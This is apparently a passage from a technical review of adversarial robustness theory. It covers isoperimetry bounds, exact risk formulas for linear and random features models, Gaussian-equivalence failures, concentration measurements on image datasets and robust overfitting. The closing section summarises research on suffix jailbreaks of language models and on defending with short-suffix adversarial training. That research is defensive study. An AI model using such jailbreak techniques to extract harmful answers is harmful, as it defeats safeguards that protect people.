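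This objection doesn't refute the theorems, because a limit that holds for every error set also holds for the ones that training produces. But it weakens them as an explanation of why trained networks fail. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains about 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to an error was 1.3, so the geometry of the digits cannot by itself explain why the network's errors are so close.

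Pal and colleagues raise a related doubt about the theorems that start from an error rate. People misread some digits, yet small perturbations hardly affect their reading. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysis is loose. A simpler explanation is that digit images are not concentrated at the relevant scale, so the theorems do not apply to them. Several groups have tried to measure concentration for real images.

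The theorems for perfect classifiers have a different problem with labels, because they count an attack as successful even when it changes the correct label. The same problem arises with linear classifiers. If two classes fill the cube evenly, every successful attack on a perfect classifier changes the correct label.

### The scale of the perturbations

The exact formulas for linear and random features models use inputs of length about √d and a Euclidean budget ε that stays fixed as d grows. Gaussian error sets expand on the same scale, so both kinds of theorem concern perturbations of order 1/√d relative to the input. Where both apply, an exact calculation is far more informative. For the linear classifier with a 1% error rate, isoperimetry guarantees that at least 3.4% of inputs lie within 0.5 of an error, while the true figure is about 39%.

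The agreement in scale holds only for Euclidean attacks. If the errors are the inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33, an attack that changes each of 3,072 coordinates by 0.03 reaches hardly any new inputs, because it moves the first coordinate by only 0.03. This is true even though the attack's Euclidean length, 1.66, might seem long enough for isoperimetry to matter. Shafahi and colleagues find the same weakness in the cube, where their bound for per-coordinate attacks is no stronger than the Euclidean one, and they give evidence that it cannot be much improved. In the exact theory of linear classifiers, by contrast, a per-coordinate budget has to shrink as 1/√d, or the attack always succeeds. That vulnerability comes from a learned weight vector spread over many coordinates, and the geometry of the inputs does not force it.

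## Computer experiments that test the exact formulas

A simulation can draw data from the distribution that a theorem assumes, train a model of finite size and compare its adversarial risk with the predicted limit. A match suggests that the algebra is right and that the limit is already accurate at that size. Simulations can also test cases that a proof leaves open. They cannot confirm that the formula holds for photographs, because synthetic data satisfy the assumptions by construction. Researchers study how much the assumptions matter by testing the same formula on different data.

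### Average risks in a hundred dimensions

Hassani and Javanmard tested their random features formula with d = 100 input dimensions, n = 300 samples and noise variance 0.5. They trained networks of many widths by gradient descent on the worst-case loss. The budgets ε included 1, 2 and a value near 0, since exactly 0 caused numerical trouble. Hassani and Javanmard describe the match with theory as excellent even at this moderate dimension. The simulated risks showed double descent near ε = 0 and harm from extra width at ε = 1 and 2.

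This agreement is closer than the proof guarantees at d = 100. It also supports the formula for training without a ridge penalty, which the proof does not fully cover.

Each dot in the plot is an average over 20 trials according to the preprint's text, but over 100 according to the caption. Ordinary least squares shows when the difference would matter. In the earlier example with d = 100 and n = 200, the squared error of the trained parameters had a standard deviation of 0.2, so an average of 20 runs is typically within 0.05 of the limit. With n = 110, close to the double descent peak, the mean is 11.1, the standard deviation is 6.2 and the limit is 10. The standard error is then 1.4 for an average of 20 runs and 0.6 for an average of 100. Near a peak, a visible gap between the dots and the curve may therefore be weak evidence against a formula, and a close match may be partly luck.

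A match between experiment and formula can be stronger or weaker evidence about the attack itself, depending on how the experimenter finds the worst perturbation. In a random features model, a search can understate the risk, while using the gradient formula assumes the first step of the proof rather than testing it. Linear models avoid this problem.

Averages also don't show the spread between runs. If half the trained networks had a risk of 1 and half a risk of 3, their average of 2 could match the prediction exactly even though the risk did not concentrate.

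### How the spread narrows

For each dimension, Sabelli ran stochastic gradient descent 30 times and shaded the region between the lowest and highest adversarial risk at every step. One experiment used noiseless least squares with ε = 0.3, and the other used logistic regression on two Gaussian classes with ε = 0.1. The learning rate was 0.3 in both. The input variances followed a power law, so the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. In both experiments, the shaded region narrowed toward the deterministic curve as the dimension grew.

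This is more direct evidence for concentration than a plot of averages, but a narrowing band alone does not establish the rate. For Gaussian fluctuations, the range of 30 runs is about four standard deviations wide. Multiplying the dimension by four halves the band if the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√d, but narrows it by only 29% if the standard deviation shrinks like d^(−1/4). Distinguishing these rates requires measuring the band's width over a wide range of dimensions.

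Another of Sabelli's simulations goes beyond his theorem, which assumes a learning rate schedule fixed in advance. At d = 800 he let the algorithm compute each learning rate from its current parameters, using two idealised rules. One rule brings the parameters as close as possible to the best ones at the next step, and the other lowers the adversarial risk as much as possible. The risk still followed the deterministic path closely. Both rules require knowledge of the data distribution, so they can't be used in practice.

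### Random signs in place of Gaussian noise

Taheri and colleagues report tight agreement between their formulas for linear classifiers and experiments in 200 dimensions. They trained with the hinge loss and a tiny ridge penalty, tested each classifier on 3,000 fresh inputs, and averaged over 20 runs. With 60,000 test inputs in all, an error rate near 30% has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, not counting the variation between trained classifiers.

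The simulations also matched the formulas on how to choose the training budget. For two Gaussian classes and per-coordinate attacks, the best training budget was usually larger than the test budget, especially when data were scarce. Under Euclidean attacks, increasing the training budget kept reducing both clean and adversarial error. When the labels were the signs of a linear score, adversarial training barely changed the adversarial error, and only more data reduced it noticeably.

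They then replaced the Gaussian noise with random signs, so each input was its class mean plus a vector whose coordinates were +1 or −1 with equal probability. The simulated clean and adversarial errors again matched the Gaussian formula, and they call the agreement perfect. They conjectured that the formulas hold for any sub-Gaussian distribution (one whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's) and left the proof to future work.

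Random signs are a favourable test because a linear classifier uses the input only through the score θᵀx, and a sum of 200 independent signs with weights of similar size is almost exactly Gaussian. The next table shows results for cases where the central limit theorem applies less well. The class means are μ and −μ with ‖μ‖ = 1. The noise always has mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, but the coordinates need not be independent. Data are unlimited, so the trained classifier has the direction of μ. The attack has a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

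| Noise | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Random signs, μ spread over many coordinates | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Gaussian vector times a random scale | 12.0% | 24.3% |
| Random signs, μ in a single coordinate | 25% | 50% |

In the third row, the squared scale is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability and is the same for every coordinate of an input. This noise is sub-Gaussian, so the conjecture, taken literally, is too broad and needs a condition that limits how the coordinates depend on each other. In the last row, the useful coordinate is 0 for half of all inputs. The classifier can only guess on these inputs, and any attack pushes them to the wrong side. Taheri and colleagues' theorem already excludes this case because it assumes the true coefficients are spread over many coordinates.

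### Where the Gaussian substitute fails

Two recent papers on ordinary training, without an attacker, show where Gaussian substitutes break down. Both find that squared loss is a special case.

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* keeps the inputs Gaussian and changes the amount of data. In the proportional regime, a random features model can learn only the linear part of a target, and the rest acts as noise. When the numbers of samples and features grow like d², the model can also learn quadratic functions, whose values need not be close to Gaussian. For example, let z = uᵀx be the coordinate of the input x along one direction u. The function (z² − 1)/√2 has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it is positive for 32% of inputs instead of 50%. By contrast, a quadratic function spread evenly over all directions is close to Gaussian, because it sums many small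 terms.

The paper compares a cubic polynomial in a single direction with a polynomial of the same degree that has random coefficients over all directions. The Gaussian substitute predicts identical errors for these two targets. In simulations using ReLU features with d = 50 and n = 1,250, the prediction for the random polynomial was right whether training used squared or hinge loss and whether testing used squared or 0-1 loss. For the single-direction target, it was right only when training and testing both used squared loss. Squared loss depends only on means and covariances, which the substitute matches by design, while the other losses depend on the rest of the distribution.

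The conditional Gaussian equivalent corrects this by keeping z and its quadratic function unchanged and replacing only the remaining components with Gaussians. For a target that depends on s directions, this adds s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian components. The CGMT still applies, so the errors can again be computed by solving a small min-max problem. The proof assumes a ridge penalty, a smooth training loss and a polynomial activation, but the corrected predictions also agree with simulations that used ReLU features and hinge loss.

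Real data sets do not clearly belong to either regime. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so n is about 77·d and about 0.1·d². For CIFAR10, n is about 16·d and 0.005·d². The pixels are strongly correlated, so the effective dimension is smaller than d and the quadratic regime is more relevant than these ratios suggest.

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, stay in the proportional regime and change the inputs instead. They separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A model's scores on new inputs may or may not be Gaussian, and its error may or may not equal the error on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. In a linear regression with 30 independent two-peaked features and 50 samples, they trained with the loss

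(1 − η)·r² + η·|r|,

where r is the misfit. At η = 0 the scores were visibly non-Gaussian, yet the Gaussian substitute predicted the error correctly. For η above 0 it no longer did. The system is small, but its size was the same at every η, so finite size alone is an unlikely explanation.

In their other test, they merged the MNIST digits 3 and 6 into one class and 4 and 7 into the other, and trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels. The classifier's scores did not follow a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and predictions based on that Gaussian did not match the measured performance. Training on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the images also gave clearly different performance. The task was probably hard for the Gaussian approximation, because a class made of two digits can easily produce scores with two peaks. The result still shows that the approximation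 can fail on ordinary images with a linear model.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also derive a correction, which reproduced both the distribution of the scores and the performance on MNIST. The score of a new input x behaves like

μ*ᵀx + α·z,

where μ* is the average of the trained parameters over many training sets, α measures how much they vary, and z is now an independent standard Gaussian. The second term is always Gaussian, so the score is Gaussian exactly when μ*ᵀx is. For independent features this fails only if a few of them carry much of the weight. For images it can also fail because pixels depend on each other. The values of μ* and α come from a version of the CGMT for non-Gaussian data, which Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture but do not prove.

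### Concentration without a Gaussian formula

The risk can be predictable even when the formula for it is wrong. Yaakoubi and colleagues prove a result that does not rely on their conjecture. It covers ordinary training with a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, such as ridge. The data can be any smooth enough transformation of a Gaussian vector, which includes the output of many image generators. Under these conditions, any function of the trained parameters that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance has a standard deviation over training sets of at most a constant times 1/√n.

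The length of the trained parameters and their distance from any fixed vector are both such functions. The adversarial risk of a linear regression also changes smoothly with the parameters, at a bounded rate as long as they stay bounded. So the adversarial risk of a ridge-trained linear model concentrates at a rate of about 1/√n for this family of data, whether or not the Gaussian formula gives the right value.

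The theorem does not cover adversarial training, because its proof requires a loss whose slope changes gradually, and the slope of the worst-case squared loss (|r| + ε‖θ‖)² jumps at r = 0. Concentration is still plausible for adversarial training because the loss is convex and the attack itself adds a penalty.

### How an attack could change the picture

What follows is inference from the form of the loss, since both papers on failures study training without an attacker.

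The worst-case squared loss contains the cross term 2ε‖θ‖·|r| as well as r², so it has the same mixture of squared and absolute error for which the Gaussian substitute failed in Yaakoubi and colleagues' regression. With ‖θ‖ = 0.5, a budget of ε = 1 corresponds to η = 0.5 and a budget of ε = 0.1 to η = 0.09. Unlike regression with ordinary squared loss, adversarially trained regression should therefore depend on more than means and covariances, and this dependence should strengthen as the budget grows.

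The error in the risk formula is limited, however, at least for a linear model whose parameters are already known. If the misfit has mean square M², its mean absolute value is at most M for any distribution, compared with 0.80·M for a Gaussian. The adversarial risk is then at most (M + ε‖θ‖)², which is at most about 11% above the Gaussian formula. In the example with M = 1, ‖θ‖ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the formula gives 2.05 and the true value cannot exceed 2.25. Heavy-tailed misfits lower the risk instead, towards 1.25 in the extreme case. These limits do not cover errors in predicting M and ‖θ‖. Classification has no comparable limits, as the 50% in the table shows.

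The norm of the attack should also matter. A per-coordinate budget penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which tends to set many parameters to zero. The score then sums fewer features, which weakens the central limit argument. In Taheri and colleagues' setting, the budget shrinks as 1/√d, so the number of nonzero parameters should still grow with d, but a fixed budget could leave only a few.

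A Euclidean attack acts more like a changing ridge penalty, and in Sabelli's numerical comparisons at d = 800 the two gave nearly the same risk throughout training. When all features are independent and equally variable, such a penalty discourages large individual parameters, which helps keep the scores Gaussian. With correlated inputs, it can make them less Gaussian. Sabelli shows that the final parameters keep the directions in which the input variance is much larger than the effective penalty and nearly lose those in which it is much smaller. In images, the directions of largest variance tend to carry large-scale structure, such as overall shape and brightness, which is often far from Gaussian.

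The random features formula can also fail for nonlinear models, because it needs gradients of nearly equal length at almost every input. If a model with enough data learns the quadratic function (z² − 1)/√2 of a single direction, the length of its gradient is √2·|z|. This length is below 0.45 for a quarter of inputs and above 1.62 for another quarter, so the same budget does more than three times as much damage to some inputs as to others. A correction for adversarial training would have to account for how z affects the gradient as well as the output.

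## Measurements on real data and trained networks

The theorems on the geometry of inputs apply to photographs only if photographs are concentrated at the scale of realistic attacks. Proof alone can't settle whether they are, so researchers have estimated their concentration from samples of images. Exact formulas for the adversarial risk exist only for linear and random features models, so the evidence for deep networks also comes from measurement.

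### How concentrated are photographs?

Suppose a classifier gets at least a share α of all images wrong. Whichever images those are, the geometry of the data forces its adversarial risk to be at least

h(α, ε) = min of P(x lies within ε of E), over all sets E with P(E) ≥ α.

Isoperimetry gives h exactly for Gaussian inputs, but nobody can write down the distribution P of photographs, and there are too many sets E to search. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) replaced P with a sample and restricted the search to simple shapes. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, their error set is everything outside a union of boxes. The algorithm finds training images that have many close neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It then counts how many test images lie in the error set or within ε of it.

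The shapes must be simple because a flexible set can adapt to the sample. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on training images did not hold on test images. For boxes, they prove that the best value on the sample converges to h as the number of boxes and the number of images grow together. The proof assumes that the search finds the best boxes, which their algorithm cannot guarantee.

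On CIFAR10, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), the algorithm found an error set that contained 5.9% of the test images and had 18.1% within reach, meaning inside the set or within the budget of it. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.7%. The best error set the algorithm found of at least that size had 29.2% of images within reach, but attacks fooled the network on 53.0%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the figures were much closer, at 8.3% for the error set and 10.7% for the network.

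Such a search can only overestimate h, because it may miss a set that expands more slowly. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, showed that the overestimate was large. They searched over half-spaces, whose distance from any image has a closed form. Their algorithm starts from the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and adjusts them to find directions along which an attack has little effect compared with that variation.

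They first tested the method on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where the right answer is known. With α = 5% and a budget of one standard deviation per coordinate, the true value of h is 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.4%, and the boxes gave 89.8%. On images, the half-spaces also did far better:

| Images | Budget per pixel | Minimum error α | Within reach, boxes | Within reach, half-spaces |
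|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The theorem behind the method requires on the order of d·ln(d)/δ² images for an accuracy of δ. For CIFAR10 and δ = 0.05, that is about ten million, ignoring constants. But the figures in the table do not depend on this theorem. Prescott and colleagues fixed each half-space before counting the test images, so the measured fraction is an ordinary sample proportion. With 30,000 test images, its standard error is about 0.14 percentage points.

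An error set made up of the darkest 5% of all images shows why half-spaces work well here. An attack of 8/255 per pixel changes an image's average brightness by at most about 3% of the full range, so it can move only images slightly brighter than the cut-off into the set. Photographs differ in overall brightness by much more than this, so they are not concentrated at this scale.

At a clean error of 5%, the geometry of the inputs does not force a high adversarial risk on CIFAR10, so concentration of measure cannot explain why robust classifiers fail on about half of the images. The estimates do not show whether any training method could find a classifier whose set of misclassified inputs expands so slowly.

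### Errors that a learner would actually make

No sensible classifier would fail on exactly the darkest images, but h allows for such error sets because it ignores the labels.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, therefore required the error set to contain images that people find hard. For each image, label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people choosing the assigned label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

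An image labeled "cat" has an uncertainty of 0.2 if 90% of people call it a cat and the other 10% call it a dog. A value of 1 means that another label is as popular as the assigned one, and 2 means that everyone chose the same other label. The measurements use CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 over all these images and between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust models got wrong.

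Zhang and Evans then searched for error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a budget of 8/255 and a clean error of about 8%, the best set they found left 82% of images that an attacker could not move into it, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels. The best adversarially trained model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%. The best models have since passed 70%, narrowing the gap.

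They describe 82% as about the maximum achievable robustness, but their search has the same one-sided error as the earlier ones. Finding a set that leaves 82% of images safe shows that the true limit is at least about 82%, and a better search could raise it, just as half-spaces improved on boxes. Label uncertainty may therefore explain part of the gap between real models and the geometric limit, but how much is unknown.

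Another of their experiments suggests that it is small. They let an adversarially trained network refuse to classify the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen to 60.7% if attacks had fooled the network on every refused image. Highly ambiguous images are thus almost always vulnerable, but they account for less than two of the 40.5 percentage points of failures.

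### Localisation and image resolution

The impossibility theorems might also not apply to images if image distributions are localised, meaning that most of their probability lies in a set of very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They shrank each picture to several sizes to vary the dimension while keeping the content the same.

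For each class, they aligned a box with the principal components of the images, made it just large enough to hold them all, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, so λ is zero if every side has length 1. If λ stays constant and positive as the dimension grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. The values below are averages over the classes.

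| Images | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For the seeds, the mean side length drops from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume therefore shrinks even faster than exponentially.

Part of this increase may come from the method. The box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a colour image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 coordinates. The researchers therefore turned the 300 photographs in each seed class into 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. With so few images per dimension, the box is too small in many directions. By a standard formula for Gaussian data, this would raise λ by about 0.39 at 96 × 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32 × 32, even if the 30,000 images were independent. Because the images are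 variants of 300 originals, the true distortion could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for the whole increase of 2.1.

Most of the localisation also has little to do with the classes, so the test does not measure how well separated they are. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, so any collection of photographs fills a tiny part of the space. For all the seed images together, λ was already 2.31 at 96 × 96 pixels.

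The result rules out the impossibility theorem for classes of bounded density as an explanation for these attacks. The theorem is informative only if π times the mean squared change per pixel exceeds λ. The attacks in this study typically needed a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ or less, so the product was typically at most about 0.0003, while λ was at least 0.66 for every class.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher resolution made networks easier to fool. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures with and without defences, on images of 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell from 2.4 · 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 · 10⁻⁵ as resolution increased.

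The Euclidean distance to these errors grew from about 1.7 to 4.6. If it had stayed constant, as in the Gaussian theorems, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39 instead of 5.6. If the larger images had only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the best achievable robustness, measured by mean squared change, would have stayed the same. The measured network falls between these two cases. The study does not determine whether this is due to the geometry of the images or the architecture of the networks.

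### Robust overfitting and the variance of trained networks

In long runs of adversarial training, a network often gets worse on attacked test images while its worst-case loss on the training images is still falling, which is known as robust overfitting. The usual remedy is to stop training early. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) among the work showing that early stopping improves robustness. The theorems on infinitely wide networks described above suggest that robust overfitting happens partly because long training fits the noise in the labels.

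To look for the source of the errors, Yu and colleagues split them into bias and variance. They measured error as the squared distance between a network's predicted class probabilities and the right answer. Averaged over training sets, this error is the sum of the bias, which is the error of the average prediction, and the variance, which is the spread of individual predictions around that average. To estimate the variance, they divided the training images in half, trained a network on each half and compared the predictions.

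They did this for training budgets of up to 20/255 on CIFAR10, and up to 16/255 on CIFAR100 and ten ImageNet classes. On clean test images, the bias rose steadily with the budget and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the robust interpolation threshold, the smallest budget at which the network can no longer fit the attacked training images (in practice, where its error on them exceeds 2%). This resembles double descent, since a larger budget makes the data harder to fit, much as a narrower network would.

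Early stopping moved both the peak and the threshold to a smaller budget. It lowered only the variance, which was the smaller part of the error, and slightly raised the bias. At a budget of 8/255, extra unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance, on clean and on attacked images, while starting from a pretrained network mainly reduced the bias.

The peak in variance appeared in some simplified settings but not others, which suggests what causes it. It appeared when training used fresh random noise in every batch instead of an attacker. When the noise was added once and kept fixed, the variance only rose. The variance also only rose in a two-dimensional classification problem, but it peaked in a 20-dimensional version of the same problem. The popular picture of a jagged boundary winding between boxes in the plane is therefore a poor guide to adversarial training in high dimensions.

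Yu and colleagues found that logistic regression on two Gaussian classes was enough to produce the variance peak. They used 100 examples in 100 dimensions, class means of length 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 per coordinate and a Euclidean attack. The peak occurred at the robust interpolation threshold. The bias dominated, although it dipped slightly before rising. For these values, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's separability formula gives a threshold at an attack budget of about 0.71 in the limit of large systems. Below this threshold, fully converged adversarial training finds the same direction for every budget, so the rise in variance there must come from the length of the parameter vector or from stopping training before it converges.

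Adversarial risk can be predictable even when variance in this sense is high. In the earlier least-squares example with two samples per dimension, the prediction for a new input has a variance of about 1 across training sets, regardless of the system's size. The adversarial risk still concentrates because the parameters shift in a different direction for each training set but by almost the same distance. The study of deep networks measured how much individual predictions vary, so it does not show whether the networks' adversarial risk concentrates.

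On CIFAR10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, making a residual network up to 20 times wider reduced the variance. Beyond a certain width, the bias, which made up most of the clean error, barely improved. The results showed no sign of the harm from extra width that Hassani and Javanmard predict for random features models under attack.

### More random features, more robustness

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report a more direct conflict with that prediction in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input, and a random features model approximates a kernel machine more closely as the number of features grows. They trained random features models with 10,000 to 60,000 features on three sets of small grayscale images: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits).

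With Gaussian-kernel features, both clean and robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features, whether the models were trained with squared loss or cross-entropy. With enough features, the models were often more robust than ordinary networks.

Results differed for the Laplace kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance rather than squared distance. Under squared loss, clean accuracy still improved with more features, but robust accuracy varied erratically. Under cross-entropy, robust accuracy did rise, although the first measurements greatly overstated it. On KMNIST with a budget of 8/255, one such model had 85% accuracy against an attack that used its gradients, but 30% against an attack that used only its outputs. The gradients were misleading, so the first attack does not reliably measure this model's robustness. For the Gaussian features, the gradient attack was the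 stronger of the two.

The random weights are a likely reason for the exception. The features are waves such as cos(wᵀx), which stay between −1 and 1 for any w, but the slope of each wave is proportional to ‖w‖, the length of w. For the Laplace kernel, w comes from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the mean of ‖w‖² is infinite. The model's outputs can therefore converge as features are added while its gradients do not, and the attacker exploits the gradients.

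Yadav and colleagues conclude that their results call into question the practical validity of Hassani and Javanmard's prediction. They suggest that the theory is pessimistic because it assumes isotropic features, but they did not vary this property in their experiments. The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Hassani and Javanmard | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial, with no ridge penalty | Ordinary, with a tuned ridge penalty |
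| Data | Gaussian inputs and a linear target | Images in ten classes |
| Features | ReLU | Random waves |
| Measure of harm | Squared error under attack | Share of images classified correctly under attack |
| Features per training example | From below 1 to far above 1 | About 0.2 to 1 for ten classes; about 0.4 and 1.7 for pairs of classes |

The training loss alone cannot explain the clash, since Gaussian features also improved under squared loss. Attack size is also an unlikely cause. A change of 8/255 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of up to 0.88, about 7% of the length of a typical Fashion-MNIST image. Scaled by input length, that corresponds to a budget of about 2 in Hassani and Javanmard's setting at the same dimension, where they predict that extra width does harm over part of the range.

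The difference in data probably matters a great deal. A linear target needs only a few features per input dimension. The image models had between 13 and 77 features per dimension, and their clean accuracy was still rising because extra features helped them represent the classes. At those widths, extra features give the theoretical model almost none of this benefit.

The training method also matters. When a random features model is trained without an attacker, its coefficients and gradient are largest near N = n, where it has as many features as training examples. Beyond that point, a wider model can become harder to attack. The ridge penalty flattens the peak. Hassani and Javanmard's prediction concerns models fit to attacked data, and these experiments do not test it on such models.

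The experiments also barely covered the overparametrised range. Each collection has 60,000 training images, so even the widest models for ten classes had only about as many features as examples. The comparisons between pairs of classes reached about 1.7 features per example, and the Gaussian features became more robust there too. These results are good evidence against a general rule that more features reduce robustness. A direct test would require training random features models adversarially on images, with N well above n.

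### How much robust accuracy varies between runs

In the same study, Yadav and colleagues repeated their random features experiments with different random seeds, which redraw the first-layer weights. Robust accuracy was stable from seed to seed for Gaussian features but highly variable for Laplace features. They attribute the variability partly to the heavy-tailed weights of the Laplace features. The contrast fits the theory of random features, whose proof requires gradients of nearly equal length.

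They also trained fully connected networks with several seeds and found only minor variation in clean and adversarial accuracy, so they present results for a single seed. This agrees with concentration but is a weak test of it, because changing the seed changes the starting weights but not the training images. The concentration theorems also cover the randomness of the sample. A stronger test would train many networks on separate samples and measure how the spread of their adversarial risk changes with the size of the system. Yu and colleagues split training sets in a way that allows this kind of comparison, but they used the splits to study predictions.

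### Attack length in language models

Adversarial training can also make language models harder to jailbreak, that is, to trick into answering harmful requests. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker adds a string of text, called a suffix, to the request. Training on such prompts teaches the model to refuse them, but the computation required rises steeply with the length of the suffix. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how long the suffixes used in training need to be.

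Their theory replaces the language model with a single layer of linear attention, and the conversation with a regression problem. Each prompt contains Gaussian inputs xᵢ with targets wᵀxᵢ, where w is new in every prompt, and the model has to predict the target for one further input. The attacker appends M more examples and can move each of their inputs by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The robust error is the expected squared error after the worst such change. If M_train is the number of attacked examples in training and M_test the number at test time, the bound on this error depends on

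√M_test / M_train.

If the attacker's suffix quadruples in length, training suffixes need only double to keep this ratio the same. At a ratio of 1, training with 20 attacked examples would correspond to a test with 400.

The theorem's bound concerns generalisation to attacks that are longer at test time than in training. This differs from the robust generalisation gap, because training minimises the expected error over all possible prompts, so there is no finite sample to overfit.

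Fu and colleagues then trained five open language models on suffixes of various lengths and attacked them with suffixes of other lengths. The attack success rate correlated clearly and positively with √M_test / M_train, where M is now the suffix length in tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

The real models therefore followed the direction of the bound, which is useful to defenders whatever the exact formula is. The correlation is weaker evidence for the square root, because success rates that rise with the length of the attack and fall with the length used in training would also correlate with M_test / M_train and many other ratios. Singling out the square root would require comparing how well these alternatives fit the same measurements.
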